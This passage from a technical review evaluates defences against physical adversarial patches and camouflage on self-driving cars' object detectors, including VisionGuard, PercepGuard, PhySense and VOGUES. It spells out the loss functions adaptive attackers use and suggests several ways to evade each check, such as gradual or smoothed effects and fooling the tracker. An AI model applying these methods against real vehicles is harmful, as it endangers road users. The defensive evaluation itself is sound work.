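The measured alarm rates were much worse. Mu took 100 dashcam videos from the driving dataset BDD100K and digitally pasted a patch into a copy of each. For patches shown at more than 0.8 times their original size, ADAV detected 95% of attacked frames, and 83% of its alarms were correct. Together with the overall accuracy of 88%, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 19%, or five to six frames per second of normal video. For smaller patches, ADAV detected only 52% of attacked frames.

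Mu accepts the false alarms because the second stage often finds nothing to cover in a clean image. The effect on the detector's mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1, supports this. The table compares ADAV with local gradient smoothing, a defence that weakens abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

| Defence | Precision under attack | Precision without attack | Frames per second under attack | Frames per second without attack |
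|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.46 | 63 | 63 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 0.30 | 0.38 | 35 | 35 |
| ADAV | 0.36 | 0.44 | 20 | 56 |

ADAV recovered more than half of the precision lost to the attack and reduced precision only slightly on clean video. But under attack it is too slow for a camera that records 30 frames per second. The averages also don't show which objects the second stage covers by mistake. It might cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, because this changes the output suddenly and in one small area, much as a patch does.

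The test conditions favoured the check because each patch appeared abruptly, between one and ten seconds into the video, after ADAV had collected clean references. Mu assumes that the first half-second is clean, or that another defence has cleaned it. A real patch on a sign or a car usually comes into view at a distance, so it looks small at first and then grows in the frame.

The queue can also carry a mistake forward. If ADAV misses an attacked frame, it stores the faulty output as clean and uses it as the reference half a second later. In a 2.3-second gap like the one Cao and colleagues recorded, ADAV would compare the output with detections from before the attack for only the first half-second. After that, the reference would include the pedestrian only if ADAV's second stage had restored the missing detection.

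Mu ran no adaptive attack, but argues, without testing this, that a patch that changes over time would still have to pass the comparison between frames. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a patch suitable for such a test, which changes on a screen carried by a robot car. The patch's optimisation includes a term that aligns the false box with a target position, so that the attack is more likely to succeed when other sensors also detect an object there. An attacker could similarly add ADAV's squared difference to the optimisation and introduce the effect in small steps.

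### VisionGuard: looking for erratic driving

*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the ego vehicle's actual movement with a forecast from its recent movement, rather than comparing images or detections. The reasoning is that a patch with an unsteady effect makes the car drive unsteadily. A car brakes smoothly when it detects a normal stop sign, but if it keeps losing and regaining the detection, it brakes, releases the brake and brakes again.

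The quantities compared are the vehicle's position, heading and speed. They come from GPS and from an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a model of motion, produces the corrected state $s_t$. A statistical model called ARIMA then makes two forecasts from earlier states. The short-term forecast $\hat{s}^{\,S}_t$ covers one state and uses five states spread over the previous 25 frames. The long-term forecast $\hat{s}^{\,L}_t$ comes from a series of five future states and uses the last five frames. VisionGuard issues a warning when both forecasts are wrong by more than a set amount:

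$$\|s_t-\hat{s}^{\,S}_t\|>w_1\quad\text{and}\quad\|s_t-\hat{s}^{\,L}_t\|>w_2$$

Normal braking for a red light can trigger a warning, so VisionGuard adds up the forecast errors over the next $l$ steps and raises an alarm only if the total exceeds a third threshold, $h$. In the main simulations, $w_1$ was 0.2, $w_2$ was 0.4 and $h$ was 10. After an alarm, the car ignores further commands from its driving system and slows to a stop.

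VisionGuard uses the car's movement as evidence, so it needs no box around the object and can respond to hiding, creating and misclassification attacks. In one comparison of 45 simulated runs, it detected every SLAP hiding attack and every ShapeShifter misclassification attack. PercepGuard, which needs an object track, detected all the ShapeShifter attacks but none of the SLAP attacks.

Han and colleagues report testing nine attacks, and their table of detection rates lists seven combinations of attack and goal. VisionGuard detected all seven in every run in clear weather. It also detected three of the attacks in every run in each of nine simulated settings, including rain, fog and a damaged road. But detection was slow. Most alarms came 5 to 6.5 seconds into the run (frames 50 to 65, at the simulated camera's 10 frames per second). A late alarm still counts as a detection, so the detection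 rate does not show how often the car could still have stopped safely.

The main road test used one attack, a printed stop sign designed with the SLAP method to go undetected. A small unmanned vehicle started 10 m from the sign at 5 m/s. VisionGuard detected the attack in all 30 runs. With an ordinary sign, it raised false alarms in 3.3% of runs on the right of the road and none on the left. The alarm came at frame 40 of a 30-frame-per-second video, when the vehicle would have been about 3.3 m from the sign if it had held a steady 5 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 2.1 m with firm braking of 6 m/s², but 3.7 m with gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², which is more than the distance left. VisionGuard also detected every attack in 15 other road scenarios with pedestrians nearby.

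Heavy rain, dense fog and a very bumpy road caused false alarms. In an analysis of the threshold $h$, Han and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, depending on the attack and the setting. Perfect separation of attacked and normal runs would give an AUC of 1, so no threshold in that analysis could have detected every attack without false alarms. The best length for the warning period depended on the car's speed and was 100 steps at 45 km/h and 50 steps at 90 km/h.

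### Whether an attacker can make the effect steady

VisionGuard depends on the claim that no physical attack can work consistently throughout an approach. Han and colleagues support this claim with a theorem that the probability of fooling the detector in every frame falls exponentially with the number of frames. But the proof multiplies single-frame success probabilities as if the frames were independent, which they are not. The theorem also covers only attacks that fool the detector in every frame, which an attacker doesn't need to do.

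They also reviewed the videos of published attacks and found interruptions in the attacks. Their table gives no interruption times for several attacks, including TPatch, which hid a stop sign continuously for several seconds in Zhu and colleagues' road tests.

Han and colleagues did not test a patch optimised to keep the car's movement smooth. They varied the thresholds against existing attacks and argued that current methods could not produce a sufficiently robust patch. They acknowledged that an attack triggers no warning if it keeps the forecast error below $w_2$. They also described an attacker who projects a pattern, waits for the warning period to end and projects it again, but they excluded projectors and screens from their tests. They assumed that GPS and motion measurements were trustworthy.

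### Objects hidden from the first frame

The next table shows how each check responds in three unfavourable cases. Most entries are deductions from how the checks work. Han and colleagues' road test did begin with the patched sign ahead of the vehicle, but the patch's effect was unsteady.

| Check | Patch in view from the start | Effect begins gradually | Object never detected |
|---|---|---|---|
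| AdvIT | The pseudo-frame contains the patch too | Each frame differs little from its prediction | Neither output has a box |
| Weighted average precision | An alarm is possible if the altered copy weakens the patch | An alarm is possible once the two versions differ for $R$ frames | An alarm is possible if the object appears in the altered copy |
| ADAV | The first references are already wrong | Each change can stay below the threshold | The reference lacks the object too |
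| VisionGuard | An alarm is possible if the effect makes the car drive erratically | The car's movement may change too smoothly for a warning | The car drives on at a steady speed |

The case in the last column is the most serious. If the detector never reports a stop sign, its output shows an empty roadside in every frame, which is consistent. VisionGuard has the same problem one stage later, because a car that keeps a constant speed is the easiest to forecast.

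If a patch already works in the first frame where the detector would normally have found the object, there is no earlier detection to remove, so these checks have no sudden loss to flag. The attack does not have to begin at the start of the drive.

If the patch stops working at close range, the detector suddenly finds the sign, and this correct output is inconsistent with the earlier frames. ADAV could then hide the sign again, because its second stage looks for the pixels that changed the output and covers them, and here those pixels belong to the real sign.

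## Does the object move like the thing it is labelled as?

If a patch makes the detector label a car "person" in every frame, comparing the labels across frames won't reveal the attack. But the car still doesn't move like a person, so comparing its label with its track can detect the attack, even if the patch was already working when the car came into view. PercepGuard makes this comparison. Later systems add other physical evidence, such as an object's size or component parts.

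### How PercepGuard infers a class from boxes

PercepGuard does not process the image. For each frame, its input is the box that the tracker assigned to the object, written as four numbers between 0 and 1:

$$b_i=(x_i,\ y_i,\ h_i,\ w_i)$$

These are the coordinates of the box's centre, its height and its width. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, combines each new box with a summary of the earlier ones:

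$$g_i=R_\theta(b_i,\ g_{i-1}),\qquad c'=\arg\max_k\ C_k(g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the summary after frame $i$, $R_\theta$ is the network with learned parameters $\theta$, and $C_k$ is the confidence that a final layer assigns to class $k$. Once the track is long enough, PercepGuard compares $c'$ with the detector's class after every new frame.

The position and movement of a box can help identify the object inside it. In the driving dataset BDD100K, Man and colleagues found that cars cluster near the centre of the picture and pedestrians towards the sides. A pedestrian on the pavement starts near the centre when far away and drifts to the edge as the ego vehicle approaches. A car ahead tends to stay in the centre, while an oncoming car appears near the centre and soon leaves at the side. The network learned such patterns from bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks.

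On unattacked tracks, accuracy levelled off at about 95% after four or five frames. The figure of 0.17 seconds for five frames assumes a camera recording 30 frames per second, but the test videos had only five frames per second. Five frames of that video cover about one second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m. Five boxes recorded within 0.17 seconds would be almost identical and show much less movement. Man and colleagues do not report accuracy for five boxes at 30 frames per second.

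They also searched, in 181 tracks of ten frames, for the smallest change to the boxes that made the network infer a different class. In over 87% of cases, the altered boxes overlapped the originals with an IoU of 50% or less. An attacker therefore usually has to move or reshape the boxes a great deal, using a patch that covers only part of the object.

### What an adaptive patch has to achieve

An attacker who knows about PercepGuard needs the detector to output "person" and the recurrent network to infer "person" from the boxes. Man and colleagues expressed this as a minimisation with three terms:

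$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|+\mu_{MC}\,L_{MC}+\mu_{ST}\,L_{ST}$$

The change to the pixels inside the patch is $\Delta$, and $\|\Delta\|$ measures its overall strength. The patch's area is fixed in advance. The misclassification loss $L_{MC}$ and the evasion loss $L_{ST}$ are

$$L_{MC}=\max_{x}\Big[\max_{k\neq\bar c}P_k(x)-P_{\bar c}(x)\Big],\qquad L_{ST}=\max_{k\neq\bar c}C_k(B)-C_{\bar c}(B)$$

where $\bar c$ is the class the attacker wants, $P_k(x)$ is the detector's confidence in class $k$ for frame $x$, and $C_k(B)$ is the recurrent network's confidence after the altered boxes $B$. Each loss falls below zero when the attacker's class has the highest confidence. Because $L_{MC}$ takes the worst frame, the patch has to work in every frame. Both weights $\mu$ were 100, so the optimisation gave misclassification and evasion priority over a weak, inconspicuous pattern.

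The attacks in the next table tried to turn cars into pedestrians in BDD100K videos, with images of 416 by 416 pixels.

| Patch (pixels) | Attacker knows the check | Misclassification rate | Detection rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | No | 83.47% | 99.63% | 0.3% |
| 40×40 | No | 89.41% | 100% | 0% |
| 60×60 | No | 92.94% | 100% | 0% |
| 20×20 | Yes | 73.25% | 98.74% | 0.92% |
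| 40×40 | Yes | 80.49% | 90.33% | 7.78% |
| 60×60 | Yes | 87.6% | 85.67% | 12.55% |

With a small patch, adding the evasion term lowered the misclassification rate by ten percentage points and the detection rate by less than one, which is a poor trade-off for the attacker. With the largest patch, misclassification fell by only about five points, while detection fell by more than 14. A larger patch gives the optimisation enough pixels to change both the class and the shape of the box.

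Man and colleagues also simulated a projector that could light up more than half the pixels in the image, covering everything except the sky. PercepGuard's detection rate on BDD100K fell to 42.35%. The attack success rates reported for this test do not match the paper's formula. With a misclassification rate of 88.08%, the formula gives a success rate of 50.8%, but the paper reports 62.7%. In a second version of the test, on simulated driving data, the formula gives 2.8% and the paper reports 1.9%. At least one of the figures reported for each version must be wrong. If the reported success rate for BDD100K is correct, the detection rate was only about 29%. At either detection rate, PercepGuard missed most of the BDD100K attacks.

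### Vehicle speed as a second source

A track shows movement relative to the camera, which can be ambiguous. Suppose two cars drive one behind the other at 30 mph. In the second car's video, the first car hardly moves. If a patch makes its box tall and narrow, the track also fits a pedestrian standing in front of a stationary car. The speed of the ego vehicle resolves the ambiguity, since

$$v_{\text{object}}=v_{\text{ego}}+v_{\text{relative}}$$

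In this example the object must be travelling at about 30 mph, too fast for a pedestrian.

Man and colleagues therefore added two velocities to the network's input, the ego vehicle's velocity from its speed sensor and the object's velocity relative to the vehicle from lidar or radar. Each has three components, so the input grew from four numbers per frame to ten. They trained and tested this version in the driving simulator Carla, with random errors added to the velocities. The table shows the results for adaptive 60×60 patches when the attacker can also falsify readings from some of the other sensors.

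| Sensors under attack | Misclassification rate | Detection rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 88.76% | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 89.90% | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 90.47% | 85.26% | 13.33% |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 90.85% | 72.74% | 24.76% |

Man and colleagues credit the speeds with raising the detection rate from about 86% to 99%. But the 86% comes from real video with five classes and no speeds, and the 99% from simulated video with three classes and speeds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the speeds. They report no adaptive attack on the simulated data without speeds. On the same simulated data, falsifying the speed sensor as well as the camera lowered the detection rate by 14 points, which is better evidence that the network relied on the ego vehicle's speed. The false alarm rate in the simulator was about 8%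 with or without the speeds.

Falsifying the lidar had much less effect because the boxes already reveal relative speed. An object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance $D$, so its size $s$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{s}\frac{ds}{dt}=-\frac{1}{D}\frac{dD}{dt}$$

If the ego vehicle closes at 5 m/s on a car 50 m ahead, the car's box grows by 10% per second. A false relative speed from the lidar would therefore be inconsistent with the change in box size. The boxes do not reveal the ego vehicle's own speed in the same way.

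When an attacker falsified all three sensors, the detection rate was 72.74%, lower than the 85.67% that PercepGuard achieved on BDD100K with boxes alone. Man and colleagues suggest that a network with more inputs is easier to fool. They also argue that the attack would be very hard to carry out, because the attacker would need to synchronise three separate attacks, and the known attack on speed sensors works only from a few centimetres away.

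### Tests with a monitor and a projector

For the physical tests, Man and colleagues displayed the adversarial pattern on a 40-inch monitor mounted on the back of a pickup truck and followed the truck in a car with a dashcam. In other runs, a portable projector on the dashboard cast the pattern onto the vehicle ahead. People drove both vehicles, and the researchers analysed the 45 videos afterwards, using speeds from the dashcam's GPS. They tested in a parking garage by day and night, but on the street only at night, because sunlight overwhelmed both the monitor and the projector. An attack counted as effective if the detector output the wrong class in three successive frames.

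PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%. These attacks included both optimised patches and ordinary pictures of people and stop signs. The optimised patches worked less often than in simulation. Patches from attackers who ignored the check caused misclassification in 52.2% of tests on the monitor and 27.3% with the projector. For adaptive attackers, who took the check into account, the figures were 45.5% and 20%. PercepGuard detected every patch of either kind that caused misclassification.

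This result is weaker than it sounds because the road tests had little chance of finding a bypass. The adaptive patches measured 20×20 pixels, because that is how large a 40-inch monitor appears from 5 m away, and patches of that size had succeeded in less than 1% of attempts in simulation. Man and colleagues did not physically test the 60×60 patches that had succeeded in 12.55% of attempts. There were also few adaptive attacks, because all 45 attacks were divided among eight combinations of attack and device. Even if ten were adaptive, detecting all ten would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26% (at 95% confidence).

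The attacker needs fine control to reshape the boxes, but in the tests the boxes jumped about more on real video than in simulation. The adaptive patches made the boxes even less steady, so the tracks looked less like a pedestrian's.

Man and colleagues also argue that the cost of equipment protects the vehicle. They estimate that a 60×60 patch at the same distance would need a 120-inch outdoor display costing about $40,000, and that a projector bright enough for daylight would cost about $375,000 second-hand. But the patch on a 40-inch monitor would also reach about that size at 1.7 m, a distance that is possible in slow traffic. A large printed pattern would be far cheaper than a display, but it might be weaker because it can't change between frames, as the attacker's pattern could in the simulations.

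Both missed attacks showed ordinary pictures of people on the monitor, with the vehicles moving at only 2 mph. Pedestrians can walk at that speed, so the movement matched the label. Better training would not remove this failure, because it follows from the speed equation. Man and colleagues point out that a human driver could react in time at such speeds. A driverless vehicle would need other evidence in car parks and traffic jams, where cars and pedestrians move at similar speeds.

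The 96% also has no matching false-alarm rate. The researchers trained the classifier for the road tests on simulated driving so that it could use the speeds. A classifier trained on simulated data and tested on BDD100K had raised false alarms on 17% of unattacked objects. Speed information might lower that figure on real roads, but the garage and street results do not show whether it did.

### Adding size, texture and nearby objects

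A tall box in the middle of the road can belong to a pedestrian, but a pedestrian is not 4 m long and does not have a metal surface. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, combined four kinds of evidence:

- For size, a neural network estimates a 3D box around each object from the camera image. PhySense then uses the sizes of known objects in a dataset to compute how probable each class is.
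- For texture, it samples eight small regions of the object and counts patterns of light and dark pixels. A classifier converts these counts into class probabilities.
- For behaviour, a recurrent network processes the object's position, size, velocity and acceleration over time. It recognises actions such as turning left, and fixed rules exclude actions that the measured motion rules out.
- For interactions, a set of rules identifies pairs of objects that react to each other. If one vehicle keeps matching the speed of an object ahead, for example, that object is more likely to be a vehicle too.

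PhySense joins this evidence in a conditional random field, a statistical model that assigns labels to all the objects in a scene together. Each object is a node in a graph, and each interaction is an edge between two nodes. The model seeks the labels $y$ with the highest total score:

$$E(y)=\sum_k\Big[\sum_f p(y_k\mid f)+\sum_b p_b(k)\,w_1(y_k)\Big]+\sum_{(k,j)}I_{kj}\,w_2(y_k,y_j)$$

The first term adds up the probabilities of label $y_k$ given size and texture. In the second, $p_b(k)$ is the probability that object $k$ shows behaviour $b$, counting only behaviours that belong to the label. In the third, $I_{kj}$ is 1 if objects $k$ and $j$ interact and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned from data and determine how much behaviour and interactions count for each class. If PhySense's label differs from the detector's, it raises an alarm and outputs its own label as a correction.

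Yu and colleagues tested PhySense with three published attacks, one of which uses projected light. They added the attack patterns digitally to two datasets of real driving, nuScenes and KITTI, and to videos from the Carla simulator.

| Dataset | Patch size | Detection rate | Correct label restored | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Large | 99.65% | 98.34% | 5.14% |
| nuScenes | Small | 100% | 98.15% | 4.76% |
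| KITTI | Large | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| KITTI | Small | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Carla | Large | 99.88% | 98.86% | 5.05% |
| Carla | Small | 99.85% | 98.94% | 5.23% |

Most errors confused cars with trucks, which matters little because a vehicle reacts similarly to both. The detection and correction rates cover only objects that the detector labelled correctly before the attack. The paper's separate false-negative rates are hard to reconcile with the table. For large patches on nuScenes, PhySense restored the correct label in 98.34% of cases, which leaves 1.66% wrong, but the paper gives a false-negative rate of 5.43%.

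Yu and colleagues measured what each kind of evidence contributes by removing one at a time and retraining the system. The full system restored 98.3% of labels correctly, which fell to 70.2% without size, 83.3% without behaviour, 87.0% without texture and 88.6% without interactions. Movement therefore helped, but less than size. The 3D boxes that supply size are an obvious target, because PhySense estimates them from the same camera image that contains the patch. The camouflage in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* could shift a vehicle's 3D box without changing its label, although nobody has reported testing it against PhySense.

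On a computer with a high-end graphics card, the check took an average of 0.037 seconds per input, most of it spent analysing texture. Sampling one region instead of eight reduced the share of restored labels to 95.2%, so sampling fewer regions could save time on a slower computer, with some loss of accuracy. In a simulated drive, the extra processing moved the car's path by less than 3 cm on average in each direction.

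The road tests used a Tesla Model 3, printed patches, monitors and a projector. Yu and colleagues copied the videos from the car's cameras to a USB drive and processed them with the detector YOLO v3 and PhySense, so the tests do not show whether the patches would have fooled Tesla's own driving software, or how that software would have used an alarm from PhySense. PhySense restored slightly fewer correct labels on these recordings than on the datasets, mainly because passing objects sometimes blocked the view.

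### Checking for wheels, heads and limbs

PercepGuard and PhySense start from the detector's boxes, so neither can check an object the detector has missed. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by searching for an object's parts separately. A pose estimation model, which locates points such as joints, finds a pedestrian's head, torso and limbs or a car's wheels, roof and bumpers. VOGUES then pairs each set of parts with a box from the detector or tracker. A set of parts without a box suggests a hiding attack, and a car's parts inside a box labelled "person" suggest misclassification.

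VOGUES mainly targets tracker hijacking, in which a patch moves an object's track away from the real object. PercepGuard may accept the false track because a hijacked car can appear to make an ordinary lane change. VOGUES detects the mismatch because the object's parts are still at its true position, where there is no track, and no parts are found where the track has moved. An attacker might project a realistic pedestrian at the false position, but the real pedestrian's parts would still lack a track. A second recurrent network checks whether the parts move as they should for the object's class.

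VOGUES detected 99.49% of digital attacks and about 94% of physical ones when the attackers did not know about the check. Muller and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 1.78% for driving and 2.98% for surveillance cameras. They also give an overall rate of 3.29%, which cannot be an average of these two because it is higher than both. VOGUES does not cover attacks that make the system detect an object that isn't there. For example, a realistic picture of a pedestrian has a head and limbs, so its parts agree with the false label.

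*Spatiotemporal Consistency* (Muller, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a short overview by several of the researchers who built PercepGuard and VOGUES, calls the approach "A Universal Defense Against Attacks on Autonomous Systems" in its subtitle. Tests of the two systems do not support "universal". PercepGuard cannot check hidden objects and can accept a wrong label for an object that moves slowly enough, and VOGUES cannot detect realistic false objects.

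### What happened when other researchers ran the checks

Yu and colleagues ran the published code for PercepGuard on their own attacks. It detected 95.9% of them, close to the original result, but it also flagged 23.3% of unattacked objects instead of 5%. It often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles. In some attacked videos, the patch worked only intermittently and left gaps in the track. The object then seemed to jump between positions, and PercepGuard classified it as a faster type of object. Such a patch can therefore trigger an alarm but also mislead a system that uses the track to work out the correct class.

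PhySense also did worse in a later comparison. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nuScenes with small patterns of projected light. PhySense restored the correct label in 72.8% of cases, compared with about 98% for small patches on the same dataset in the original paper. Liu and colleagues used a newer detector and different patch sizes, so the results are not directly comparable. Both reruns also come from researchers who were presenting a competing method and had no particular reason to tune the older one. Still, the differences are large enough that a vehicle maker should not assume it would get the original figures with its own detector and roads.

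The method of Liu and colleagues replaces a simple comparison of two labels with a measure of how strongly they disagree. One part of a neural network estimates class probabilities $P^{\text{vis}}$ mainly from the object's appearance, and another estimates $P^{\text{kin}}$ from its motion and size. The disagreement at time $t$ is

$$E_t=D_{KL}(P^{\text{kin}}_t\,\|\,P^{\text{vis}}_t)+D_{KL}(P^{\text{vis}}_t\,\|\,P^{\text{kin}}_t)$$

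where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If $E_t$ exceeds 0.2, the system uses the class inferred from motion instead of the one inferred from appearance.

The method also separates smooth movement from the rapid jitter of the boxes, which other trackers treat as noise. Jitter can reveal a patch whose effect is unsteady even when the object's overall path looks normal. In example videos, $E_t$ stayed near 0.05 without an attack and rose to 0.6–0.9 during one. Sharp braking briefly pushed $E_t$ to the threshold or slightly above it, so an emergency stop by the car ahead could cause a false alarm when the ego vehicle most needs the correct class.

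In the same test with small projected patterns, the new method restored the correct label in 83.5% of cases, about 11 percentage points more than PhySense. It was also faster, at 0.015 to 0.019 seconds per frame. All the patches were added digitally to existing datasets, so these results don't measure losses from printing, projection or a real camera.

### How the newer checks fared against adaptive attackers

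All the systems described here faced some form of adaptive attacker, but the tests differed in strength and in what they measured.

| System | Adaptive attack | Result in digital tests | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Gradients through the detector and the track classifier | 85.67% detected with 60×60 patches and no speeds | All detected, but only with 20×20 patches |
| PhySense | Genetic search | 12.0%, 7.0% and none of the patches achieved a bypass | Attacks rarely succeeded |
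| VOGUES | Attack on the tracker and the part detection together | Evasion required a stronger pattern | Attacks designed digitally failed |
| Liu and colleagues' method | Gradients through the detector and the defence | Correct label restored in 72.4% to 78.6% of cases | None |

Yu and colleagues could not compute gradients through all of PhySense because some of its steps, such as fixed rules, cannot be differentiated. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best patterns in a set of candidates. Their first strategy disrupted the texture and behaviour analysis, and 12.0% of the resulting patches bypassed PhySense at least once. The second optimised the patch on the final outputs of the detector and PhySense, and 7.0% of patches bypassed it. The third tried to exploit the way PhySense carries labels forward from earlier frames, and no patches succeeded.

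These low percentages partly reflect a limited search. Yu and colleagues expected the second strategy to be better in principle because it uses all the evidence, but each candidate pattern required a run through all the training examples. They acknowledge that unlimited time and queries could produce stronger patches. The first strategy also did not target size, although removing size had done the most damage in their experiments. An attacker could train a neural network to imitate the components that block the gradients and optimise the patch through that network. Attackers have overcome blocked gradients in many image defences, so the difficulty of this search is weak evidence that no effective patch exists.

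Muller and colleagues measured how strong an adaptive pattern had to be to evade VOGUES. In their paper's summary, they report that it had to be 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on trackers, and in the introduction, 49.9% stronger than in an attack that ignores VOGUES. The second figure is a fairer measure of what the check adds, because it compares attacks with and without the need to evade it. A pattern about one and a half times as strong may be too bright for a cheap projector, but this is a much smaller obstacle for an attacker who can use a better one, since a physical patch has no fixed limit on its strength.

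Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the architecture and parameters of both the detector and the defence, but not the validation data used to set the threshold. Against attacks not adapted to the defence, their method restored the vehicle's correct label in 92.1% of the nuScenes cases in which the patch fooled the detector. This fell to 78.6% when the attacker smoothed the movement of the boxes and to 72.5% when the attacker suppressed their jitter. An attack that directly minimised $E_t$ while changing the class the detector assigned reduced it to 72.4%.

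The results partly support the claim that appearance and movement are hard to falsify together. The attacker who minimised $E_t$ usually brought it close to the threshold but not down to its normal level, so some disagreement remained. A lower threshold would detect more of these attacks but also raise more false alarms when a car ahead brakes sharply. The tests assumed that the attacker did not control the tracker, which supplies the motion for the comparison. Tracker hijacking, which Ma and colleagues achieved with a printed patch on a real car, could undermine that assumption.

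## What does a second camera viewpoint reveal?

Checking an object's movement requires a track, which an attacker can falsify by hijacking the tracker. A second camera allows a check without tracking, because two images taken at the same moment can be compared. The second camera may capture the object from an angle at which the patch fails, so that the outputs for the two images don't match. Comparing the views may also show that a supposed pedestrian is flat.

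These two kinds of evidence need different camera positions. If $B$ is the distance between the cameras, called the baseline, and $D$ the distance to the object, the angle between the two lines of sight is roughly

$$\theta\approx\frac{B}{D}$$

in radians. For two cameras 0.5 m apart on a windscreen, this is about 3 degrees at 10 m and 0.7 degrees at 40 m. Such a pair can measure depth at short range, but a patch looks almost the same to both cameras. To view an object 10 m away from directions 30 degrees apart, the cameras would have to be more than 5 m apart, so the second one would have to be on another vehicle or at the roadside.

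### How much effect a patch loses at another angle

Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*, measured how well a patch works in views it was not optimised for. They pasted a patch that hides people from YOLO v2 into images from one camera, the reference view, and used a perspective transformation to show how the patch would look from other angles. They photographed 18 people from seven angles and at two distances, and made one patch using the reference view alone and another using both the reference and 60° views. The table shows the share of people the detector still found. Without a patch, it found everyone.

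| Angle | Patch made from one view | Patch made from two views |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 70.6% | 64.7% |
| 30° | 75.0% | 72.2% |
| 60° | 91.7% | 100% |
| 90° (reference) | 38.9% | 27.8% |
| 120° | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| 150° | 92.9% | 82.1% |
| 175° | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The one-view patch hid 61% of people in the reference view but only 8% in the 60° view, which is 30 degrees to one side. If both figures cover the same people, a camera at 60° would have found at least 86% of those hidden from the reference camera. Including the 60° view in the optimisation did not make the attack more effective there. With at most 36 photographs per angle, one photograph changes a result by about three percentage points.

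The effect did not fall steadily with angle, although both patches worked better at 5° than at 60°. The method may be partly responsible, because a perspective transformation between two images is exact only for points on one plane, and a person is not flat. A printed patch might behave differently at steep angles, where the camera captures it almost edge-on.

Tarchoun and colleagues also ran tests on Wildtrack, a set of pedestrian videos from seven cameras. In one reference view, the patch reduced the number of people detected by 94%. In the three other views of the same group, the reduction was 47%, 48% and 84%. With a different reference camera, the reduction in one view was only 9%.

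Wildtrack also shows why cross-checking views can be difficult. Even without a patch, YOLO v2 found between 8% and 44% of the people, depending on the camera, so the views would often disagree about who was present. A check that treated every disagreement as an attack would constantly raise false alarms. A missed person is evidence of a patch only if the detector is reliable from both angles.

### Camouflage that works from many sides

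A patch on one side of a car leaves the other sides unchanged, but an attacker can cover the whole car in a pattern, which researchers call adversarial camouflage. A program renders a 3D model of the car from many viewpoints and optimises the pattern over all of them. This extends the averaging that Athalye and colleagues used for their toy turtle.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes two difficulties in making a pattern on a car work from many viewpoints. First, each image shows only part of the car, so each optimisation step can improve only the visible part of the pattern, while a term that keeps the pattern smooth acts on all of it. The method therefore adjusts the optimisation to what is visible from each viewpoint. Second, the attack may come to depend on a few small areas and fail if something blocks them. To prevent this, the method covers random blocks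 of the pattern during optimisation, which spreads the effect over the surface. A second camera is then less likely to view the car from a side where the pattern fails.

Camouflage can also target detectors that already combine several cameras. A bird's-eye-view detector converts the images from cameras around the vehicle into one map of the surroundings as seen from above, and finds objects in that map. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, attacked the map directly. For each scene, they computed it once with the camouflaged car and once without any car, and minimised the difference:

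$$L=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\left|F_i^{\text{car}}-F_i^{\text{empty}}\right|$$

Here $F_i$ is the $i$-th value in the map, and $M$ is the set of differing values within 15 m of the car's distance and 15 degrees of its direction. Restricting $M$ to this area was essential because the car influences only about 3% of the map. When Lyu and colleagues used the whole map, the camouflage had almost no effect.

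Lyu and colleagues tested the camouflage in simulation on six-camera detectors, which they had adapted to simulated images. For the detector BEVFormer-base, average precision for cars fell from 0.618 with normal paint to 0.191 with the camouflage. A small patch from earlier work lowered it only to 0.601, and five camouflage patterns designed for single-camera detectors lowered it to between 0.559 and 0.593. The comparison favours the new method because they did not re-optimise the older patterns for this task.

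The attackers then wrapped a full-size Audi in the printed pattern and photographed it with six cameras. With the camouflage, each of four detectors missed between 42% and 64% of the cars it had found in normal paint. The attackers had optimised the pattern against only one of these detectors, which missed 49.6%.

The camouflage's effect still varied with the car's position. In simulation at 180 degrees around the ego vehicle, average precision was 0.641 with the camouflaged car 15 m away and 0.001 with it 40 m away. Part of this variation may come from the detector's own weaknesses, since there are no figures for a normally painted car at each position. A second observer could still find a camouflaged car that the first one missed. However, Lyu and colleagues did not report how often two observers would miss the same car, which is needed to judge how well a cross-check would work.

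Combining six cameras also does not check them against each other. The cameras face different directions, so most objects appear in only one or two images, and the detector merges everything into one map, leaving no separate estimates to compare. The AD$^2$ detector is one attempt to learn such a comparison, using three cameras.

### A patterned object beside a normal car

An adversarial pattern can hide a car even when it is on a separate object nearby. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) placed a computer-generated cylinder, 2 m tall and 0.6 m wide, next to cars in images from nuScenes. They optimised its shape and surface to hide the cars and to create false detections elsewhere. The cylinder had the correct size and perspective in every camera and stayed in the same place over successive frames.

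A plain grey cylinder served as a control, because any object that size blocks part of the view. With realistic occlusion, the patterned cylinder removed or displaced 51.5% of the vehicles that the detector BEVDet had found beside the grey one. The figure was 50.1% for BEVDet4D, which also uses earlier frames, so the extra frames barely helped. It was 32.2% for BEVFormer. A vehicle counted as found only if its detected box overlapped the true one by at least 50%.

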